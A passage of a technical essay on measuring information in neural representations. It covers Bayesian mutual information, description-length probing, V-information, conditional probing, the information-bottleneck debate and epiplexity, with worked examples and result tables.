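Pimentel and Cotterell prove with a counterexample that the data-processing inequality fails for Bayesian mutual information. Let $X$ be drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$. Let $Z = X-\mu$, and let the label $T$ be 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-Z})$. Subtracting a constant is one-to-one, so $X$ and $Z$ have the same mutual information with $T$.

The agent knows how $X$, $Z$ and $T$ are related but does not know the mean $\mu$. Suppose that the true mean is 10, the agent considers 10 and 14 equally likely, and it observes $X=12$. If the mean is 10, then $Z=2$ and the probability that $T=1$ is 0.88. If the mean is 14, then $Z=-2$ and the probability is 0.12. The average is 0.5, so the agent's expected surprise is 1 bit. If it observes $Z=2$ instead, it can predict 0.88 without knowing the mean, and its expected surprise is 0.53 bits, so the processed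 value is more informative to this agent than the original.

In a blog post, Nottingham, who notes that she has no training in the field, objects that the extra information comes in through the choice of function. Nobody can subtract the true mean without knowing it, and the agent doesn't know it. She makes the same objection about decrypting a message, since one must already know something about the language to recognise the plain text among many candidate outputs. Her main concern is pre-trained networks, because the equation that compares the vectors with the sentence leaves out the vast amounts of text used to train them.

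The objection and the theorem are compatible, although neither source works out how. A smaller example makes this clearer. Let $T$ be a fair bit, and let $R$ always be its opposite. The true mutual information is 1 bit, since $R$ determines $T$. Now suppose an agent knows only that $R$ is either always a copy of $T$ or always its opposite, and considers both equally likely. It learns nothing about $T$ from $R$. If we flip $R$ and tell the agent that the result is a copy of $T$, it gets the full bit. One labelled example would have the same effect, because a single pair of values for $R$ and $T$ shows whether $R$ is a copy or the opposite.

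Whether the "copy of $T$" is a function of $R$ alone depends on the probability distribution. Under the true distribution, the relation between $R$ and $T$ is fixed, so the copy is a function of $R$ and the data-processing inequality holds with equality. The agent is uncertain about this relation, so it cannot compute the copy from $R$ without also knowing whether to flip. Given $R$, the copy still adds a full bit about $T$. The inequality requires the chain $T \to R \to \text{copy}$, which does not hold under the agent's beliefs. The Poisson example works the same way, with the unknown mean in place of the unknown relation. In both cases the inequality is not violated, because its premise fails.

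Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, prove a data-processing inequality for learners whose prior is correct, meaning that the true parameters are drawn from that prior. Suppose someone fixes a function in advance, knowing nothing about the true parameters beyond the prior, and applies it to both the training examples and the new one. On average over the prior, the best prediction from the processed data is no better than the best prediction from the original data, because a learner with the original data could apply the function itself.

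The words "on average over its prior" are essential. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that $R$ is a copy of $T$, when it is in fact the opposite. The agent then gives the true value of $T$ a probability of only 0.1, for a surprise of 3.32 bits, and its Bayesian mutual information is −2.32 bits. Throwing $R$ away, which requires no outside knowledge, would raise this to zero. But the agent expects $R$ to be a copy nine times out of ten, and would then gain 0.85 bits. Its average gain is $0.9\times0.85 - 0.1\times2.32 \approx 0.53$ bits, so from its own point of view it should keep $R$.

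Pre-training supplies the outside knowledge. BERT's vectors are a function of the sentence once the weights are fixed, but the weights depend on the training text, which contains a great deal of evidence about English that the probing agent lacks. If we give the agent that text too, the vectors become something it could have computed, and Xu and Raginsky's result applies again. An ideal learner that had read all of BERT's training text would get nothing more from BERT's vectors than from the sentence. (It would also need unlimited computation, which Xu and Raginsky assume. *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, a 2026 paper, argues that for observers with limited computation, deterministic processing can itself create information.)

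Nottingham is therefore right about where the information comes from, but this doesn't make Bayesian mutual information a bad measure for probing. People who probe a pre-trained network usually want to know what its training has contributed, and the measure would hide that contribution if the observer were given the training text.

Probes in actual experiments are also less coherent than Xu and Raginsky's learner. An experimenter gives an MLP the same prior over its weights whether it reads BERT's vectors or fastText's, and does not derive its beliefs about one from its beliefs about the other. Even multiplying all the vectors by 1,000 could change how such a probe learns. Turgeman and Tirer (2025) find in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* that processing the input before classification can raise a trained classifier's accuracy when the training set is finite, although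 it cannot help an optimal classifier.

### Learning curves in four languages

Pimentel and Cotterell measured how quickly Bayesian mutual information rises with the amount of data in Basque, English, Marathi and Turkish. They compared vectors from BERT and two of its successors, ALBERT and RoBERTa, with fastText and random codes, using the same two tasks as in 2020, identifying parts of speech and grammatical relations.

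Each task had 50 experiments, with data sizes from a single example to the whole treebank, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each experiment used one randomly chosen architecture, with up to two hidden layers, for every kind of vector. The priors made an agent without data consider all tags equally likely, with or without the vector, so all the curves start at zero.

In English, ALBERT yielded the most information about parts of speech, ahead of BERT and RoBERTa. In the other three languages, multilingual BERT yielded about as much as fastText at the data sizes available. Learners needed much more data to extract information from the random codes, but with enough English data they extracted nearly as much as from fastText. This agrees with the theory, because the random codes and fastText have the same true mutual information with the tag. A comparison at a single data size would have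 shown the gap between them, but not that it narrows with more data.

For parts of speech, the curves in English, Basque and Turkish seemed close to levelling off, but for grammatical relations they were still rising at the largest data sizes. Pimentel and Cotterell note that either the task is harder or the vectors encode the answer in a form that is harder to extract. The rising curves can't show which explanation is right, because the learner would need more data in either case.

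With little data, the agent predicted grammatical relations in English less well with vectors from the BERT-type models than with no vector at all. FastText vectors improved its predictions even then. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute the worse predictions to overfitting, in which the agent finds spurious patterns in its few examples because the vectors have many dimensions and the prior is weak.

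Some of this harm may come from an approximation. A Bayesian agent averages over all plausible settings of its weights, but nobody can compute this average exactly for an MLP, so Pimentel and Cotterell used the single most probable setting instead. Suppose two settings fit the data equally well, but for a new word one gives the correct tag a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. Averaging their predictions gives 0.5, a loss of 1 bit. Picking one setting at random gives an average loss of 3.3 bits, because the loss is so large when the correct tag gets a probability of 0.01. With little data, many settings fit equally well, so the approximation is likely to be worst where the negative values appear. A fully Bayesian agent with the same prior might have shown less of this harm, or none.

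The plotted curves also don't follow one agent as it learns, because each of the 50 data sizes has its own architecture. They estimate what a learner can achieve with a well-chosen architecture. The main plots leave out any run that did worse than another with the same amount of data or less. The low-data losses therefore show more clearly in a separate plot, which fits a smooth curve to the English results.

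### Adding up the learning curve

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) predates Pimentel and Cotterell's work and measures the effort of learning in another way. In its setup, a sender has the vectors and the tags, a receiver has only the vectors, and the sender must transmit the tags in as few bits as possible. A good probe helps, because a tag to which it gives probability $q$ takes only $-\log_2 q$ bits. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the message must also convey the probe in some way. The total number of bits is the *description length* of the tags.

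In the *online code*, sender and receiver train identical probes as the message arrives. Voita and Titov used the Penn Treebank, with 950,028 words for training. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the tags with a code that treats all 45 tags as equally likely, at about 5.5 bits each. Both sides then train a probe on these 950 words, and the sender uses it to encode the next 950. They train a new probe on everything sent so far, encode a larger block, and so on, until a probe trained on half the data encodes the other half. If each block held a single word, the total would be

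$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log_2 q(t_n\mid r_n,d_{n-1}).$$

On average, the $n$th term of the online code length is the probe's cross-entropy after $n-1$ examples. The online code adds up the whole learning curve, whereas Bayesian mutual information uses only its value at one point. A representation that a probe learns from quickly therefore gets a short code, even if probes on other representations eventually reach the same cross-entropy.

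In the *variational code*, the sender transmits the probe's weights explicitly, describing each only as precisely as the predictions require. The code length for the weights is the divergence between the resulting distribution over weights and a prior. Training minimises the total code length of the weights and the tags, and removes units that add more to the description of the weights than they save on the tags.

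Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which every word type has a random tag. The table gives results for an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, with online code lengths in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
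| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the first layer, the probe's accuracy is 5.6 points higher on real tags than on random ones, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. The variational code gives similar results. For the first layer, it keeps 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones.

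On the embedding layer, accuracy is higher for random tags than for real ones. One would expect this from the mutual information, because the layer's vector identifies the word, which determines its random tag but not always its real one. Voita and Titov call the result a mistake that description length corrects. But the two measures disagree because the random tags are more predictable in principle but take more examples to learn.

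Description length also distinguishes trained from untrained networks, which mutual information cannot do if both networks are injective. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the embedding layer with random matrices. The first layer's online code for phrase types, such as noun phrase, grew from 570,000 to 1,081,000 bits, nearly as long as the embedding layer's 1,149,000. For parts of speech, accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the code became about 50% longer. These differences come mostly from how quickly a probe can learn from the vectors.

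According to Voita and Titov, description length is also more stable than accuracy. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second with one random seed, but lower accuracy with another. The first layer always ranked ahead by description length, and the conclusions based on this measure held across ten probe architectures. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

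### The dependence on sample size

A description length is computed for a particular dataset, so the ranking of representations can change as the dataset grows. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) found this with ELMo in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. The embedding layer had the shortest code with 461 labelled words (885 nats, compared with 1,009 for the first contextual layer), but the longest with 474,838 words (92,403 nats, compared with 52,649).

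They also describe an artificial task in which this must happen. Each input is a string of $d$ random bits, and its label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a fixed, secret set of positions are 1. One representation is the raw string, and the other is the correct label, flipped with some probability.

With $d=100$ and a 10% chance of a flip, a learner with the noisy label can use it at once, but always needs about 0.47 bits per label. A learner with the raw strings can solve for the secret by elimination, as with linear equations. It needs one bit for each label whose string is not a combination of earlier ones, which happens exactly 100 times, and none for the others. The noisy label therefore has the shorter total code up to about 213 examples. At 150 examples, the learner with the raw strings almost certainly predicts perfectly, so its Bayesian mutual information is 1 bit, against 0.53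 for the noisy label. Its total code is still longer because it includes the 100 bits needed to learn the secret.

(The noisy label is another case of knowledge hidden in a function, since nobody could compute it without the secret.)

As the dataset grows, the total description length goes to infinity whenever some uncertainty about the tags remains, because every new tag costs at least its true conditional entropy on average. Whitney and colleagues therefore subtract this unavoidable cost. What remains is the *surplus description length*, the total extra surprise that comes from still having to learn:

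$$\mathrm{SDL} = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\left[H_q(T\mid R,d_{n-1}) - H(T\mid S)\right].$$

In the artificial task, the raw strings have a surplus of exactly 100 bits. Specifying the secret, which is one of $2^{100}$ possibilities, also takes 100 bits. Pimentel and Cotterell prove more generally that, for an agent with well-formed and consistent beliefs, the surplus is the information that the data provide about the agent's parameters.

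Whitney and colleagues wrote that the surplus is bounded. Pimentel and Cotterell replied that it goes to infinity if the parameters are continuous, because an exact real number takes infinitely many bits to specify. This is true of ordinary probes, whose weights are continuous, but the surplus can grow very slowly. In a regular model with $k$ parameters, the extra surprise per example after $n$ examples is typically about $k/(2n)$ nats, which adds up to about $\tfrac{k}{2}\log_2 n$ bits. With one parameter, going from a thousand examples to a million adds only about 5 bits.

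Pimentel and Cotterell count it as an advantage that only Bayesian mutual information converges. This is a doubtful advantage for comparing networks, because the measure converges to the same value for all injective networks. The surplus may diverge for each of two networks, but if the extra surprise eventually shrinks at the same rate for both, the difference between their surpluses can settle at a finite value that reflects how much harder one was to learn from.

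Whitney and colleagues recommend a version that avoids infinity altogether. The experimenter chooses a tolerable cross-entropy $\varepsilon$ and counts only the surprise above it:

$$\mathrm{SDL}_\varepsilon = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\max\left(0,\; H_q(T\mid R,d_{n-1}) - \varepsilon\right).$$

The sum is finite if the probe's loss eventually falls below $\varepsilon$ and stays there, and Pimentel and Cotterell's argument doesn't apply to it. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 nats, ELMo's first contextual layer had a surplus of 2,765 nats and its second 7,070. The first reached the target after about 238,000 words and the second only with all 474,838. The embedding layer never reached it, so the method gave only a lower bound of 40,882 nats for its surplus. With 461 words, the method gave only lower bounds for all three layers. The result also depends on $\varepsilon$. With all the data, the first layer's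 cross-entropy was 0.08 nats and the second's 0.09, so a target between the two would have left the second layer without a finite value.

One can also measure the surplus against the probe's own final loss. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the area between the learning curve and its final level as the number of bits needed to describe the final predictor. Voita and Titov had split their online code in a similar way. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a measure for fine-tuning, the further training of a pre-trained model, by subtracting $n$ times the final model's loss on test data from the online code length. This can be computed without knowing the true entropy, but a learner that stops improving too early gets a smaller value than its surplus, because the baseline is its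 own poor final loss.

The measure should be close to zero if each example's label is drawn separately at random, because nothing learned from the training labels then helps on test data. Training labels do help in Hewitt and Liang's control task, because each word keeps the same random tag and a probe that has memorised the tag can predict it in new sentences.

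## How much can an observer with limited computation or precision extract?

A learner that has no way to express the right rule can't learn it, even from unlimited data. Pimentel and Cotterell proved that as such a learner's data grows, its Bayesian mutual information converges to V-information, which depends only on the true distribution and the predictors the learner can use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* proposed V-information as a measure for observers with limited computation.

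### Predictors from a fixed family

Let $\mathcal V$ be a family of predictors. Each predictor $f$ takes a representation $r$ and returns a probability distribution $f[r]$ over the tags. It also has a distribution $f[\varnothing]$ for the case in which the observer has not seen the representation. The *V-entropies* are the lowest cross-entropies that the family can reach or approach, with and without the representation:

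$$H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid R) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[R](T)\right], \qquad H_{\mathcal V}(T) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](T)\right].$$

V-information is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to T) = H_{\mathcal V}(T) - H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid R).$$

The averages use the true distribution, so the observer is limited only in its choice of predictors. If the family contains every function, V-information equals mutual information. If the family contains only linear probes, V-information is the best score in bits that a linear probe could get on the representation. For a numerical property and a suitable family of linear predictors with Gaussian errors, V-information equals the variance that a linear regression explains.

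The family must satisfy a condition called *optional ignorance*. If a predictor in the family can output some distribution, the family must also contain a predictor that outputs that distribution for every input, including the empty one. Linear probes satisfy this condition because setting the matrix to zero leaves only the constants.

Without optional ignorance, V-information could be negative. Suppose $T$ and $R$ are independent fair coins, and every predictor that sees $R$ has to give heads 90% for one value of $R$ and tails 90% for the other. Such a predictor's average surprise is 1.74 bits, while an observer who has not seen $R$ can predict 50–50 and average 1 bit, so the information is −0.74 bits. Optional ignorance adds a predictor that sees $R$ and still predicts 50–50, which brings the information back to zero. The Bayesian agent must act on its beliefs and can't ignore what it sees,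 so its information can be negative.

Enlarging the family can't raise the V-entropies. If the family already includes every constant prediction, $H_{\mathcal V}(T)$ equals the ordinary entropy $H(T)$. In that case, enlarging the family can't reduce V-information, and V-information can't exceed $I(T;R)$.

### One split on a number line

In the four-sentence language, any four distinct codes have 0.811 bits of mutual information with the tag. Suppose an observer can split the number line only once and must make the same prediction for all codes on the same side of the split.

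The four cases are coded 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the only verb, in "love your neighbour", has code 2. The best split is between 2 and 3, which leaves a noun and a verb on one side and two nouns on the other. One bit of uncertainty remains in half of the cases, so the V-entropy is 0.5 bits and the V-information is $0.811 - 0.5 = 0.311$ bits. Either of the other splits would leave the verb with two nouns and yield only 0.123 bits of V-information. If the verb has the lowest or highest code, one split separates it from all the nouns.

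| Codes | Best split | V-information | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | between 2 and 3 | 0.311 | 0.811 |
| 2, 1, 3, 4 | between 1 and 2 | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| 40, −7.2, 0.001, 3 | between −7.2 and 0.001 | 0.811 | 0.811 |

The codes in the last row look arbitrary, but they happen to put the verb at one end.

Swapping the codes 1 and 2 is a one-to-one function, yet it gives this observer an extra half bit, so the data-processing inequality fails for V-information. The observer knows that code 2 is the verb but has no predictor that treats 2 differently from both 1 and 3. The Bayesian agent was instead missing knowledge, because it did not know whether $R$ was a copy of $T$ or its opposite.

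Processing a representation can help an observer only if the observer could not have done that processing itself. Suppose that for every predictor $f$ in the family, the family also contains the predictor that first applies a function $g$ and then $f$. The observer can then predict from $R$ whatever it can predict from $g(R)$, so $g$ can't raise V-information. For linear probes, this rules out any gain from multiplying the vectors by a matrix. Multiplying them all by 1,000 leaves V-information unchanged, although it could affect how quickly a probe learns from a finite sample. The nonlinear steps in a network's layers can raise linear V-information, but they can also lower it, which is why *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) distinguishes the total information in a representation from the part that a given predictor can use.

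V-information is an average, so it can be positive even when seeing the representation makes some individual predictions worse. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a pointwise version, which compares the surprise at a single example with and without the input. With the codes 1 to 4, the observer gives "noun" a probability of 3/4 before seeing the code of "love is blind" and 1/2 afterwards, so the pointwise V-information of that sentence is −0.585 bits. It is 1 bit for "love your neighbour" and 0.415 bits for each "dogs" sentence, and the four values average to 0.311 bits.

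### Decryption and the secret key

The 2020 paper illustrates the failure of the data-processing inequality for V-information with RSA, a cipher that encrypts with a public key and decrypts with a secret key. Suppose $\mathcal V$ is a class of language-processing models. The models can predict a text's topic from the plain text but hardly at all from the encrypted text, although both versions have the same mutual information with the topic. Decryption therefore raises V-information from about zero to a substantial amount.

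How much V-information a ciphertext carries about its message depends on the family of predictors allowed. Anyone who has the secret key can decrypt quickly, so the family of *all* fast programs includes one with the key written into it. V-information uses the best predictor in the family, however hard that predictor would be to find. Encryption with a fixed key would therefore hide almost nothing from this family, even though nobody without the key could find the right program.

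V-information also depends on which variable is used to predict the other. Cryptographers rely on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is apparently very hard. When V is a family of fast programs, the primes therefore provide much more V-information about the product than the product does about the primes. Storing a key in the program doesn't remove this asymmetry if the primes are new each time.

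Fixing the family also makes estimation easier. If all the log-probabilities (in nats) lie between $-B$ and $B$, the estimate from $N$ examples differs from the true V-information by at most

$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

with a probability of at least $1-2\delta$. The term $\mathfrak{R}_N$ is the *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the family can fit random noise in a sample of size $N$.

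The guarantee is weak at the scale of probing experiments. With the 203,762 English training words from the 2020 experiments and no predicted probability below 1/1,000, the second term alone is about 0.12 bits at 95% confidence, while BERT's estimated gain over fastText was 0.16 bits. An ordinary linear probe doesn't meet the condition unless one limits its weights, because large enough weights can bring the correct tag's probability arbitrarily close to zero.

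### What does a layer add to the word?

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) use V-information to return to the problem of baselines, which Hewitt had earlier addressed with control tasks in 2019. They accept the injectivity argument and conclude from it that the goal of probing is not to estimate mutual information.

Hewitt and colleagues wanted to know what a layer offers beyond the context-free word vectors at the input. Subtracting the score of a probe on the word vectors from the score of a probe on the layer penalises the layer for any information about the word that its probe can no longer read, even if the layer has added something new.

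In the toy language, subtracting the scores of separate probes misses information that one variable adds to another. Let $B$ record whether the first word is "love" or "dogs", and let $R$ record whether the second word is either "your" or "bark", without recording which. A probe on either variable alone gets 0.311 bits, so the difference is zero. A linear probe that sees both can get all 0.811 bits, half a bit more than $B$ alone, because "love your neighbour" is the only sentence with "love" first and "your" or "bark" second.

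*Conditional V-information* measures this addition:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to T\mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid B,R).$$

For mutual information, this gives the same result as subtracting separate scores whenever $R$ determines $B$, as in Pimentel and colleagues' gain. The two methods give different results when a limited probe can't recover the word from $R$.

To estimate the conditional quantity, Hewitt and colleagues trained a linear probe on the word vector and the layer's vector side by side, and another on the word vector with zeros in place of the layer's vector. They did this for five properties of English text, using ELMo and RoBERTa. The table shows the results, in bits, for ELMo's two contextual layers.

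| Property | First layer, separate probes | Second layer, separate probes | First layer, conditional | Second layer, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, fine-grained tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

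For parts of speech, much of the second layer's disadvantage disappears once the probe also has the word vector. The second layer had done worse mainly because the word itself was harder to read from it, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected. In RoBERTa, information about parts of speech seemed to decline in the later layers when measured with separate probes. Conditional probes showed that the part of this information not available from the word vector persists much deeper into the network. Conditioning made less difference for grammatical relations and left the trends for named entities and sentiment unchanged.

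One entry in the table, for sentiment in ELMo's first layer, can't be right as a measure of V-information. The conditional value is 0.17 bits, and the difference between separate probes is 0.18. The conditional value can't be the lower of the two, because a probe with both vectors can ignore the word vector. The discrepancy probably comes from rounding or from imperfect training, since the wider probe has more weights to fit. It shows that differences of 0.01 bits in the table mean little.

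*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) adds a ceiling to this design's baseline. It compares a probe's score with how well the property can be predicted from a chosen set of simpler information (the baseline) and from the full input (the ceiling). The ceiling is useful because a low score may mean only that the property is hard to predict even from the full text.

### Reading vectors at a limited resolution

An observer may have unlimited computation but read the vectors imprecisely. Suppose that it sorts each coordinate into bins and knows only which bins the values fall into. Its family $\mathcal V$ then contains every predictor whose output is constant within each combination of bins. The best of these predicts the true distribution of tags for that combination, so

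$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to T) = I(T;\mathrm{bin}(R)).$$

Binned mutual information is a special case of V-information, and the bin width is the observer's resolution. Adding noise before measuring has a similar effect, because the observer can't reliably distinguish values closer together than the typical size of the noise.

In the toy language, an observer that sorts codes into bins of width 5, starting at zero, puts the codes 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the same bin and learns nothing about the tag. Multiplying the codes by 10 puts each in its own bin, so the observer learns all 0.811 bits. The multiplication doesn't help the single-split observer, because it doesn't change the order of the codes.

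In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that a small classifier's binned information about its input rose and then fell during training. This was the main evidence for the information-bottleneck theory. A later dispute about the theory and this evidence centred on the choice of resolution.

The experiment had 4,096 equally likely inputs, so the true information was 12 bits throughout. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) repeated the measurement with smaller and smaller bins, and the curves approached 12 bits. They also point out that a continuous input to such a network has infinite mutual information with a layer, because exact real values can carry unlimited detail.

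### What was the network compressing?

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues attributed the fall to the shape of the network's activation function, tanh, which smoothly squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. They reproduced the original result with 30 bins, then replaced tanh with ReLU in the hidden layers and used 100 bins between the lowest and highest activations. With these changes, information about the input rose throughout training in all the ReLU layers.

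In a network with one hidden unit, the information measured by binning the unit's output depends on its weight and activation function. The unit multiplies a Gaussian input by the weight and applies tanh, and each output is sorted into one of 30 bins. When the weight is small, all the outputs are near zero and occupy only a few bins. As the weight grows, the outputs spread over more bins and the measured information rises. When the weight is very large, nearly all the outputs are close to −1 or 1 and fall into the two outermost bins, so the measured information drops to about 1 bit. With ReLU, half of the inputs give zero, but the outputs from the other half spread out further as the weight grows, so the measured information keeps rising.

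Saxe and colleagues also tested two suggestions from the theory's supporters, that compression makes networks generalise well and that it results from the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random part of the data at each step. They found tanh networks that compressed while overfitting and networks that generalised well without compressing. Compression also occurred with full-batch gradient descent, which has no such randomness. Networks may still discard irrelevant detail. In a linear network with 30 relevant and 70 irrelevant inputs, the information about the irrelevant inputs grew and then fell during training, but the total information showed no compression phase.

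They also point out that networks that compute the same function can have different information once one adds noise to the measurement. Consider a hidden unit that passes on an input with a variance of 1, and an observer whose reading has independent Gaussian noise, also with a variance of 1. The observer gets

$$\tfrac12\log_2(1+1) = 0.5 \text{ bits}.$$

Multiplying the hidden unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the network's output the same for every input, but the observer now gets $\tfrac12\log_2(1+100)\approx 3.33$ bits. A difference in how many bits the observer gets from two networks may therefore be due only to the scale of their activations relative to the noise.

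Goldfeld and colleagues made noise part of the network by adding Gaussian noise to every hidden unit during training and use, so information lost at one layer was also lost to the next. The data-processing inequality then holds from layer to layer, and the mutual information is finite and depends on the weights. Small amounts of noise did little harm. A network that classifies handwritten digits made about 50 errors on the validation images both without noise and with a standard deviation of 0.05, but about 2,200 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

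In these noisy networks, they traced compression to clustering. One of their examples is a single tanh unit with four inputs, three of one class and one of the other, like the toy language's three nouns and one verb. Before training, the weight is zero, so all four inputs give the same output apart from noise. During training, the outputs move apart and the information about the input rises. The three outputs of the same class then gather near the limit of tanh and merge within the noise, so the information falls. If the four inputs are equally likely and the three outputs merge completely, the unit ends with 0.811 of the input's 2 bits, exactly what is needed to identify the class.

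With more noise, the observer can't distinguish the three inputs of the same class at any stage. The information then only rises, as the two classes separate. The same unit, with the same weight changes, therefore appears to compress its input at one resolution but not at another.

Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the binned estimates in the original experiment had measured clustering. This partly supports the original observation, because the representations did change during training, even if their mutual information did not. Clusters also formed in a noisy network with linear units, which qualifies Saxe and colleagues' explanation. Both groups agree that compression has no simple connection with generalisation. When Goldfeld and colleagues constrained the weights to discourage clustering, the compression disappeared and test accuracy rose from 97% to 98%.

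Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, used networks that round their own activations, so that mutual information can be computed exactly. The output layer compressed in all their experiments, while compression in the hidden layers depended on the activation function. They concluded that binning alone had not produced the original results, but confirmed that some networks show no compression phase. For ordinary networks, they found that results could support or contradict the theory depending on the binning method.

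Coarse bins limit an observer much less when a layer is wide. Goldfeld and colleagues divided each unit's range into two bins in their digit classifier, without adding noise. Throughout training, nearly all of the 10,000 images had their own pattern of bins, even in a layer with 128 units, because two bins per unit allow $2^{128}$ patterns. They found signs of compression only when they looked at units one at a time. Coarsely rounding BERT's 768-dimensional vectors could likewise leave most sentences distinct, unless a few extreme coordinates determine the bin width, as in von Strauss's 4-bit rounding.

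According to *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), the language model OLMo2 7B first gains information during pre-training and then slowly approaches an optimal compression, and models closer to that optimum do better on six benchmarks. If OLMo2 keeps its inputs distinct, as Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem suggests, the true information about the input is constant and the apparent compression must depend on how it is measured. The correlation with performance could still be real, because how a model clusters its inputs may well affect what it can do.

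### Programs with a time limit

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* restricts the observer's running time and also counts the length of its program. For random data $X$ and a time limit $\tau$, let $\mathcal P_\tau$ be the set of programs that can assign probabilities to data, and draw samples, within the limit. The best program minimises the total length of the program and of the data encoded with its help:

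$$P^* = \arg\min_{P\in\mathcal P_\tau}\left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}.$$

The length of this program in bits, $|P^*|$, is the *epiplexity* of the data, written $S_\tau(X)$, and measures the structure that the observer can use. The second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, $H_\tau(X)$, which measures what still looks random to the observer. A long series of coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can give every sequence the same probability. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either.

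Under this definition, deterministic processing can increase information. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. If the seed has 128 bits and the output a million, the Shannon entropy of the output is at most 128 bits, since the seed determines everything. For an observer that can't break the generator, the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. The epiplexity stays close to zero because the observer finds no structure in the string. (The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which nobody has proved.)

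Other deterministic processes also produce structure. The paper's experiments used cellular automata, which are rows of on/off cells. A fixed rule updates each cell based on its own state and the states of its two neighbours. The researchers gave language models a random starting row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row after 48 steps. The starting row determines the result, so the true conditional entropy is zero for every rule. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict the result, so time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, which indicates high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Under rule 54, their predictions kept improving slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

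Reordering data can change how much information an observer with limited computation can extract, even though the Shannon information stays the same. The researchers trained models on chess games with the moves listed before the final position, then on the same games with the final position first. With enough computation, both the time-bounded entropy and the epiplexity were higher when the position came first, presumably because predicting the moves then requires working backwards from the position. With little computation, the difference disappeared.

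Processing can increase time-bounded entropy or epiplexity without revealing more about a particular label. The data-processing inequality concerns information about a third variable, such as a tag or the generator's seed. A pseudorandom generator raises the time-bounded entropy of the string while hiding the seed from the observer. A layer with more epiplexity than the one before might make parts of speech harder to predict. The quantity closest to a probe's cross-entropy is the *conditional* time-bounded entropy $H_\tau(T\mid R)$, where $T$ and $R$ now stand for all the tags and vectors in a dataset. Decryption can lower this quantity, just as it can raise V-information.

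When the measure counts the program's length, including a secret key makes the program longer by the length of the key, so the key is worth including only if its better predictions save more bits than that. If the key takes 2,048 bits and decryption saves 0.811 bits per message, the key is worth including after about 2,500 messages. With more data than that, the ideal observer has the key, because the definition still does not count the difficulty of finding the program. A footnote in the paper suggests restricting the observer to models that a given training procedure can reach, which would take the search into account.

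Nobody can search all programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity with neural networks. The simpler method measures the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss, which others have used to estimate a predictor's description length. The result is not guaranteed to be an upper bound. A more rigorous method trains a "student" model on data generated by a "teacher" and adds up the divergence between their predictions, which usually takes 2 to 10 times as long as the simpler method. The simpler method's estimates are typically several times larger, but the two methods mostly agree on which datasets have more epiplexity.

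According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), neither method gives a signal that takes little computation and can be used directly to train a network's representations. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies epiplexity to language models that generate their own training data, and sets separate limits on the observer's number of parameters and on the computation it uses to make predictions. The same data can then have different epiplexity for a small model that computes for a long time and a large model that answers quickly.

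## Which observer should probing use?

Bayesian mutual information and V-information can rank representations that have the same mutual information with the tags, but only after someone has chosen an observer. A critic can object that this replaces a vacuous answer with an arbitrary one. If the ranking of two networks depends on the experimenter's choice of probe, prior or sample size, it's unclear what the ranking shows about the networks.

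### Two observers who disagree

Two observers get different results even in the four-sentence language. One can split the number line once. The other sorts codes into bins of width 5, starting at zero, and makes a separate prediction for each bin. The codes are in the usual order, so the second code belongs to the only verb.

| Codes | One split | Bins of width 5 | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
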